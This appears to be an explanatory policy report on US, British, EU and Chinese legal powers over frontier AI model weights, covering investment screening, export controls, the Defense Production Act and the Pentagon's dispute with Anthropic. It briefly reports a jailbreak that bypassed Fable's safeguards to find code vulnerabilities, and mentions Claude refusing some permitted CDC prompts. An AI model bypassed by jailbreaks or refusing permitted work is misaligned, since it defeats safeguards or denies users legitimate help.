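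An investor with no votes lacks formal power but may still have some influence. A developer that hopes for billions more from that investor in its next round has a reason to keep it happy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted this in a 2025 memo about Gulf investment that Wired obtained. This influence is hard for a regulator to measure, and it gives the investor far less than a copy of the weights would.

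### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, covers some deals that CFIUS cannot review. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and to purchases of assets, including "ideas, information or techniques". In July 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although the company was not buying any part of the university. The government could block a license to model weights in the same way if the technology had a sufficient connection with Britain.

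Buyers must notify the British government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, and a deal completed without the required approval is void. AI is one of the areas, though the original definition covered only certain uses, such as identifying people, advanced robotics and cybersecurity. The government can generally call in a deal for up to five years after it happens, or for six months after learning of it if that is sooner. Notification is voluntary for asset deals, including licenses, so the government has to find out about an unreported license some other way.

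In the European Union, national governments decide whether a foreign investor can buy a developer. A new regulation will require every member state to screen investments in a common minimum list of sectors that includes AI, and will extend to foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU (Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026)). It applies from January 17, 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Until then, the weaker 2019 regulation applies. France would decide on a foreign purchase of Mistral under either regulation. The new one will matter most in countries that do little or no screening of AI companies today, since a foreign investor could otherwise easily buy a developer there. It covers investments, so it probably wouldn't cover a license on its own.

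China has gone furthest in practice, by ordering Meta and the AI company Manus to undo their deal. Manus had Chinese founders and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced the purchase that December and began building Manus's technology into its own products, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Chinese authorities opened their review only in January. On April 27, 2026, China's main planning agency prohibited the acquisition and required all parties to withdraw, in a short statement that did not name Meta (BNN Bloomberg, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls this probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under rules that took effect in 2021.

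China still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore, partly because it still had power over the founders. The authorities called the chief executive and chief scientist to Beijing in March, then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Work at Meta's Singapore site continued in the meantime.

The Manus case is a better precedent for stopping a takeover than for protecting weights. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude, so Meta was mainly buying software, customers and people. But the timing would have been the same for a developer with its own frontier model. Meta had months to use the technology before the order, and although an order can require shares and money to be returned, engineers keep the knowledge they gained.

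### Transfers that need no review

Several of the routes described so far involve no foreign investment. Under the CFIUS regulations, a foreign manufacturer that only licenses a US company's technology has not acquired a US business, and the same reasoning applies to a foreign company that licenses a model and receives its weights. A hosting contract is a purchase of services, so a developer can put its weights in a foreign company's data center without CFIUS reviewing the contract. Export law may still apply to both arrangements.

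CFIUS also cannot review purely domestic deals, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which changed who controls a frontier model. A domestic buyer with poor security could endanger the weights more than a careful foreign one. Britain's law allows the government to screen domestic buyers, but reviewing every domestic technology deal in the much larger US economy would be expensive.

A review can also come too late to keep model weights from a foreign buyer. A mandatory filing is due only 30 days before closing, and voluntary filers can wait longer, so the buyer may already have a copy of the weights from due diligence or integration work.

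### What mitigation agreements can add

Supporters of CFIUS can reply that a mitigation agreement can restrict more than the deal that prompted it. For example, CFIUS could clear the investment by the Gulf fund with the observer seat on condition that the developer never gives the fund its weights, keeps the observer out of technical discussions, stores the weights only in the United States, and gets approval before letting contractors into the systems that hold them. CFIUS imposed terms of all these general kinds in 2025. If the fund later asked for a license without buying new shares, the agreement could forbid it, even though CFIUS could not have reviewed the license as a separate deal. CFIUS can also impose interim conditions during a review, which could stop the parties from transferring weights early.

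This works well for deals that CFIUS reviews. It doesn't cover a passive 3% stake, a domestic buyer, or a foreign licensee that never invests, because CFIUS can bind only the parties to a deal it reviews.

The agreements also need enforcement, and the public evidence of it is mixed. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, roughly half the 79 made in 2024, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. Even if every visit concerned a different agreement or condition, about five in six received no visit. The visits can be thorough, with interviews, inspections of records and checks of who can reach protected systems. Monitors can also rely on outside auditors and companies' own reports.

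Agencies found some violations in 2025, but CFIUS disclosed no fines for that year. Pillsbury cautions that this doesn't mean there were no fines. In 2024, CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching an agreement from its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly. The fine may have made other companies more careful.

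CFIUS may also rely on such agreements less in future. It cleared about 14% of transactions with mitigation in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 8% in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*. The report's own figure for 2025 is about 7% of notices. The decline began before February 2025, when the White House announced a policy against complex, open-ended agreements and in favour of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. A developer can finish separating its network from an investor's by a set date, but a promise not to hand over the weights has to last for as long as the model would be dangerous in someone else's hands.

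## Export controls on sharing weights

Export law covers transfers that CFIUS cannot review, such as licensing weights to a foreign company or running them in a foreign data center. It applies even when both sides want the transfer or a developer is only sending files to its own office abroad.

The main US rules for civilian technology with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. An *export* means sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, and a *re-export* means sending it from one foreign country to another, according to Heal Security. An *in-country transfer* is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country.

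A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under the definition quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons, but someone on a work visa usually is.

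The table applies these terms to the weights of a hypothetical US developer.

| Transfer | Foreign data center | Foreign partner | Foreign employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | The developer copies the weights from Virginia to rented servers in Norway | The developer sends the weights to a partner in Japan | An engineer takes a drive with the weights to the London office |
| Re-export | The operator moves the copy from Norway to Sweden | The partner sends its copy to a subsidiary in India | The engineer takes the drive on from London to Paris |
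| In-country transfer | Another Norwegian company takes over the servers and the copy | The partner gives its copy to a Japanese contractor | The engineer gives the drive to another company in London |
| Deemed export | None, but showing the weights to an Indian technician in Norway is a "deemed re-export" | The partner's engineer studies the files at the developer's US office | An engineer on a work visa opens the files at the developer's US office |

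Whether a transfer of one of these kinds needs a license depends on how the regulations classify the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most commercial software can go to most countries without a license.

Sending technology abroad under strong end-to-end encryption does not count as an export, provided the sender doesn't store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. The developer could keep an encrypted backup of the weights in Norway. But to run the model there, it has to decrypt them, and giving a foreign person the keys requires the same permission as giving them the files.

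### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule created export category 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations (Gibson Dunn, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). Sending these weights to anyone in any country required a license unless an exception applied.

BIS used the amount of training computation as a proxy for a model's ability. A common estimate of that computation is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 300 billion parameters per token and trains on 60 trillion tokens needs about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold of 10²⁶. If it trained on half the data, it would fall well below the threshold but might be nearly as capable.

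The category excluded any weights that their developer had published. It also excluded closed weights less powerful than the best published model, so each stronger open release could have freed some closed models from control. As a result of these exclusions, a developer might have needed a license to send one copy to a trusted partner but not to publish the same weights online. Excluding weights that are already public makes some sense, since a license requirement can't undo their release, but it gave BIS no say over the decision to publish.

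For closed weights, the main way to avoid applying for a license was an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It had three conditions:

- The exporting company had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.
- The recipient was outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.
- The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met security standards set out in the regulations.

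So a US developer could have sent weights to a data center in Singapore, which was not among the 18 partners, if the site met the standards. If it didn't, the developer would have needed a license, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. For the 18 partners, BIS would have started from a presumption of approval.

The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. A French company training a large closed model in France on these chips could have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce such rules outside the United States, or that foreign developers would know about them.

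Companies were due to start complying with the license requirement on May 15, 2025. On May 13, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay therefore treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Mayer Brown's description was more accurate until November 2026, when the formal rescission removed category 4E091. Embargoes and restrictions on some military users still apply to weights, and Commerce can still impose a license requirement on a single company.

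### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. Fable was the public version, essentially Mythos with added safeguards, according to HSF Kramer. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick covered exports, re-exports and transfers of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

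Lutnick's order was an *"is informed" letter*, which tells one company that certain exports now need a license. Commerce doesn't have to publish such letters or ask for public comment first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and calls the breadth of Lutnick's order unprecedented.

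Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis to worry about those services. That worry doesn't explain why a Canadian lawyer or a Japanese bank also needed a license.

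The order covered both the weights and use of the models. Sending or taking a model out of the country plainly includes copying its weights to a foreign server. Mayer Brown reads the letter as also treating API access as a controlled release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) likewise describes an order to suspend "all access" by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

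Commerce had a much weaker legal basis for controlling use. A person who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer without seeing the weights. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to the Harvard essay, BIS has also said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. A bill in Congress would give the agency power over remote access, which it apparently lacked.

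The government could respond that distillation lets a foreign company recover much of a model's ability from its answers. The essay has a good reply, which is that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt shouldn't count as a deemed export just because distillation is possible.

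However, people can't read weights as they read source code, so a developer might argue that weights resemble object code and that a foreign engineer at its US office can open them freely. The 2025 rule weakened this argument by classifying weights as technology under category 4E091. According to the Harvard essay, giving someone weights is still probably a release of technology, but this is less certain without that category.

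### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had warned that people could jailbreak the models, meaning bypass their safeguards, and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. Amazon was well placed to raise this concern because it invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Officials had also worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos, according to a news article posted by Rep. Liccardo's office.

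Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

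The public evidence is insufficient to determine how serious the jailbreak was. Even if the government assessed it correctly, restricting foreigners was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The order prevented that only because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

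### Partial relief and the end of the controls

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for organizations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic described these organizations as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained under the original order.

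On June 30 Lutnick removed the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, and to work with the government on standards and releases. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Once Commerce withdrew the order, the court may have had little left to decide, so the government can still argue in a future case that API access is an export.

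In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned no such refusal and called the dispute a misunderstanding. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with the developers.

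If officials act on this threat, a developer's permission to share its weights abroad could depend on how well it gets along with the government rather than on how well the recipient protects them. The rules are also hard to know in advance. By mid-October, the administration had not published its framework for AI models, which follows a June 2 executive order on voluntary testing before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

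### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would apply to deploying restricted models overseas but not to foreigners' use of them through APIs, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore serve a customer in Brazil from computers in China, but might need permission to install the same model on the customer's servers.

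The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes a draft Chinese rule that restricts the export of a large model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. The ranking test covers strong models that needed little computation, which the 2025 US rule would not have covered, but a model's status could change whenever a competitor releases a better one. The draft bans outright the export of models trained on what China classifies as "core data".

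The controls would also cover licensing a restricted model for use abroad and changes of corporate control involving a foreign party. Meta's purchase of Manus would have been an obvious candidate for review if Manus's technology had met the tests.

Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so Kimi K3's published weights qualify even though the model exceeds the parameter limit. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit but does not qualify because it is closed. While the proposal is pending, exporters must register certain transfers in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The Chinese government thus seems to want notice before companies publish new models, which the US rule did not require. It has not blocked all large open releases, since Moonshot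 AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### What export controls can and cannot stop

Export controls work best on transfers that a developer plans and can postpone, such as those to a new foreign data center or a foreign government. Frontier developers are few, well known and dependent on government goodwill, so most will probably apply for a license if they need one. Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day, even though it disagreed with the order and lawyers seriously doubted its legality.

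The controls are much weaker once a copy is abroad. If a partner in Japan gives the weights to a local contractor, that may be an illegal in-country transfer, but BIS would find out only if someone told it. A new order can't disable an air-gapped copy, though it can keep the holder from getting the next version.

Export controls do not cover most domestic transfers. SpaceX did not need an export license to buy xAI, and a US cloud company can give American employees access to weights without one. Nationality is also a crude test of who might leak weights. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified NSA documents, was a US citizen. A deemed-export rule could exclude a careful Canadian researcher even if the American colleagues who keep access are less careful.

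Broad controls on use are also highly disruptive. The June order disabled the models for Americans as well as foreigners, and Axios reported that it weakened allies' cyber capabilities. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for options between those two extremes. China's draft avoids this disruption by not restricting API access, but it gives up the chance to limit distillation. For protecting weights, China's distinction between having a copy of a model and using it is more sensible, because a developer can close an account but can't take back a file.

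The security condition in the 2025 exception suited authorized transfers better than a nationality test, because it concerned where the weights would be. But it covered only models above the computing threshold, and it would have needed inspections to show that foreign sites met the standards. Since the exception's repeal, no published US export rule has generally required a developer to check the security of a foreign data center before sending its weights there.

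## US government powers to order a developer to hand over access or weights

Export controls can stop a developer from sharing its weights. Officials would need different powers to make a developer share them with the government, and they have never tested most of these powers on an AI company. They came closest on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its last two restrictions.

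The table lists six demands the government could make of a developer, from mildest to strongest.

| Demand | What the government would get | Likeliest legal basis | Government's chances in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the model | Documents | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Good |
| Give priority API access | Use of the model ahead of other customers | Title I, priorities | Good |
| Drop contractual limits on use | Permission for more uses of the same model | Title I, allocations | Uncertain, perhaps slightly favorable |
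| Retrain the model | A new version with fewer refusals | Title I | Poor |
| Deliver a copy of the weights | Files on machines the government chooses | Title I | Better if the developer already supplies such copies |
| Surrender custody | The only copy | An old seizure law, or a new one | Very poor |

### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct private industry for national defense. Title I lets the president compel companies to fill orders, Title III authorizes funding for new production capacity, and Title VII includes a power to collect information.

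The main provision of Title I of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), has two functions, according to Rozenshtein (2026), *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The *priorities* power lets the president require a company to perform some contracts before others. The president can also make any capable company accept a contract, and *allocate* materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as national defense requires. The government used these broader powers during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the government has barely used the allocation power since.

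A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but a conviction can also carry up to a year in prison.

The Act was due to expire in September 2026 but still appears to be in force. On October 8 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III funding. Two weeks later President Trump invoked the Act again to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Titles I and III have shared an expiry date in the past, so Congress probably extended both, though the new date is less clear. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a September funding bill extended a cybersecurity law only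 until December 11. If Congress extended the Act in the same way, the Act could lapse within days.

### Reports and priority access

In October 2023 President Biden used Title VII, through Executive Order 14110, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on training, the results of safety tests, who held the weights, and how the weights were protected. Developers did not have to hand over the weights themselves. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

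Title VII would be a poor tool for obtaining weights. It lets officials demand information and inspect a company's records and property, but only to administer or enforce the Act. They could probably justify asking which data centers store a model that the Pentagon might order, but would find it much harder to justify demanding all the model's files. A supervised inspection, with no copy leaving the developer, would be easier to defend.

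Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But requiring developers to answer questions is a weak precedent for requiring them to supply a model, and even that reporting requirement drew Republican complaints of overreach.

The Pentagon could seek priority API access through a *rated order*, which a company must fill before its ordinary orders. If the developer were short of computing power, it would have to run the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers. The government regularly uses rated orders for software and IT services, so a developer would have little chance of defeating one in court. The weights would stay where they are unless the Pentagon wanted to use the model on an air-gapped network, which would require an installed copy.

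### Dropping contractual limits

Whether the government can override a developer's usage restrictions depends largely on the difference between an existing product and a new one. Baker's argument, as Rozenshtein reports it, has three steps:

1. If a law requires companies to supply products they don't ordinarily supply, it ought to say so clearly.
2. The Defense Production Act doesn't clearly say so.
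3. The government therefore shouldn't read the Act as giving it that power.

The main disagreement is over step 1. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency take the broader view that the government can force companies to accept such contracts. The *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before officials claim vast powers, supports Baker's view. But Congress wrote the Act to direct the economy, so it plainly intended some compulsion, which favors the agencies' view.

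A Commerce Department rule, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), partly supports Baker. It lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise. A company could still challenge such a direction in court, because a regulation can't give Commerce more power than the Act does.

Rozenshtein builds on Baker's distinction to compare two demands on Anthropic:

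1. The Act clearly covers existing products and only doubtfully covers new ones.
2. Claude without its contractual limits has the same weights and abilities, so the government can call it the same product on different terms.
3. A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product.
4. The government therefore has a better case for removing the limits than for ordering retraining.

Anthropic could challenge step 2 by arguing that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. The Commerce rule lets a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so these look like regular terms.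 But Anthropic had relaxed other rules for the Pentagon, for example to permit offensive cyber operations, so the government could argue that its terms were negotiable.

Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win.

### Retraining the model

A model can still refuse a use that a contract permits, because refusals are trained into it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

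Anthropic can change an installed model only by training a replacement, so a retraining order would be close to an order for a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this argument, especially under the major questions doctrine.

The First Amendment is another obstacle, because an order to remove safeguards might force a developer to express values it rejects if its training decisions count as editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Courts have not settled how it applies to training language models.

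In practice, an unwilling developer might do the work badly, and the government would struggle to prove that the developer did so on purpose.

### Delivering a copy of the weights

The government could obtain the weights and retrain the model itself, without relying on an unwilling developer. Neither of Rozenshtein's scenarios covers a demand for the weights, but the same test applies, which is whether the developer already supplies copies of them.

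A developer that sells only API access does not supply weights to its customers. They buy answers, and the weights are the equipment that produces those answers. The Commerce rule also lets such a developer reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years.

A developer that voluntarily installs copies of a model for the government weakens its legal case for refusing to install more. A supplier that has sold some of an item it otherwise keeps for its own use must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold in the past two years. If a developer delivered three copies of a model to defense sites last year and the Pentagon ordered three more on the same terms, the developer could hardly call them a new product. This affects Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have all agreed to supply models for classified government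 networks.

But those deliveries normally give the customer permission to run an installed copy of the model, and encryption may keep the customer from reading the weights. To retrain the model, the government would need readable files, the code to run and train them, and permission to alter them. Frontier developers have not announced any sale to the Pentagon that includes all of these. Baker's objection would apply to an order for them, or for a model the developer has never released.

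The government could again point to the Act's definitions, under which "materials" includes technical information ancillary to the use of a product and "services" includes the delivery of a critical technology item. Copying existing files also takes far less work than retraining a model. Still, a court might doubt that Congress meant a phrase about ancillary information to cover a company's most valuable secret.

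The First Amendment would probably help a developer less against an order to hand over access or weights than against an order to retrain the model. If government engineers remove the model's refusals, the developer doesn't have to train the model in ways it disagrees with.

Timing is a bigger problem for the developer. Bullock expected a company to comply with an order under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which can sometimes happen within days. That works for API access but not well for weights, because the developer could not reliably get them back after winning. It would have to go to court before handing over the files, and would risk prosecution if the government's deadline passed before the court ruled.

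The government might also send the order to a contractor or hosting partner that already has a copy of the weights. The Act protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with its orders, so the developer might be unable to sue that company for breach of contract.

### Surrendering custody

The strongest order would require the developer to hand over the weights and delete its own copies, leaving the government as the only holder. Title I is a weak basis for such an order because the original Act let the president requisition property under a separate part, Title II, which Congress let expire in 1953. The government would have to argue that Title I has always included much the same power.

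The president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to order a developer to hand over access or weights. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that neither source had given him that power. A 1948 law still in force lets the president order supplies for the armed forces and take over the facilities of a company that refuses. It was written for plants and mines that produce "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that it also covers data centers and model weights.

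If Congress did authorize a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. But courts generally don't block a seizure when the owner can sue for payment afterwards, so the developer could seek compensation but generally couldn't use this right to stop the government from taking the weights.

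The amount of compensation would be hard to settle. A model that cost $1 billion to train might earn $10 billion before its successor replaced it, and the two sides would disagree about which figure to use. If the government took only a copy, the developer could keep selling the model, and its loss would depend mostly on how well the government guarded the copy.

A related law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and pay later. It doesn't cover trade secrets or require anyone to deliver files. It might matter when the government already has a copy but lacks a license for some use. But it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

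### Court orders and emergency powers

The All Writs Act, passed in 1789, lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their other powers. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI used it to seek Apple's help in getting into locked iPhones. In the best-known case, a court in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead attacker's phone, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way. A magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request because the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein).

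Handing over weights would be easier than Apple's task in one respect, because the files already exist. But a court can use the All Writs Act only to support a case or warrant it is already handling, so the Act wouldn't help the Pentagon obtain a model for general military use. Rozenshtein considers the Defense Production Act a stronger basis because it expressly allows compulsion, though judges might still refuse to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

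The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Foreign state funds own shares in several developers, so the government could try to argue that the law covers those developers' weights. The law includes the words "direct and compel", but presidents have used it mainly to freeze assets and restrict trade. It lets the president confiscate property only from foreigners involved in attacks or armed hostilities against the United States.

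Courts have also become less willing to read this law broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law's power to "regulate" imports didn't include tariffs. Three justices saw no exception for emergency laws in the major questions doctrine, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). An attempt to take a US company's weights under the same law would face a major questions objection as well as a Fifth Amendment one.

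### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Before 2026, the Pentagon showed few doubts about Anthropic. It cleared the company for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model.

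Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

At their meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

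Trump responded the next day, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. By then the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act, as Endrias and Rozenshtein noted. Even so, Hegseth said Anthropic would serve the Pentagon for up to six more months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. Neither named a law that required the company to do either.

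The ban on contractors could have hurt Anthropic more than the lost government sales, because Amazon and Google, which both host Claude, are major military contractors.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. On March 9, Anthropic challenged the use of the first law in a federal district court in California and the use of the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

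The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and exceeded its powers under a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government first argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that argument and said the company might deliver a poisoned update.

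The government's conduct also weakened its case. The day after the designation became final, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified it, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also noted that Hegseth's proposal to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 the panel upheld it 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed the kind of risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas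 wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude so it wouldn't perform some national security tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can't stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the agencies that cut off Claude on Trump's orders acted unlawfully.

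On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

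Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin underestimated its problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in its private business.

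### Whether the Pentagon demanded weights

Nothing made public suggests that the Pentagon demanded Anthropic's weights. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides negotiated only over terms of use.

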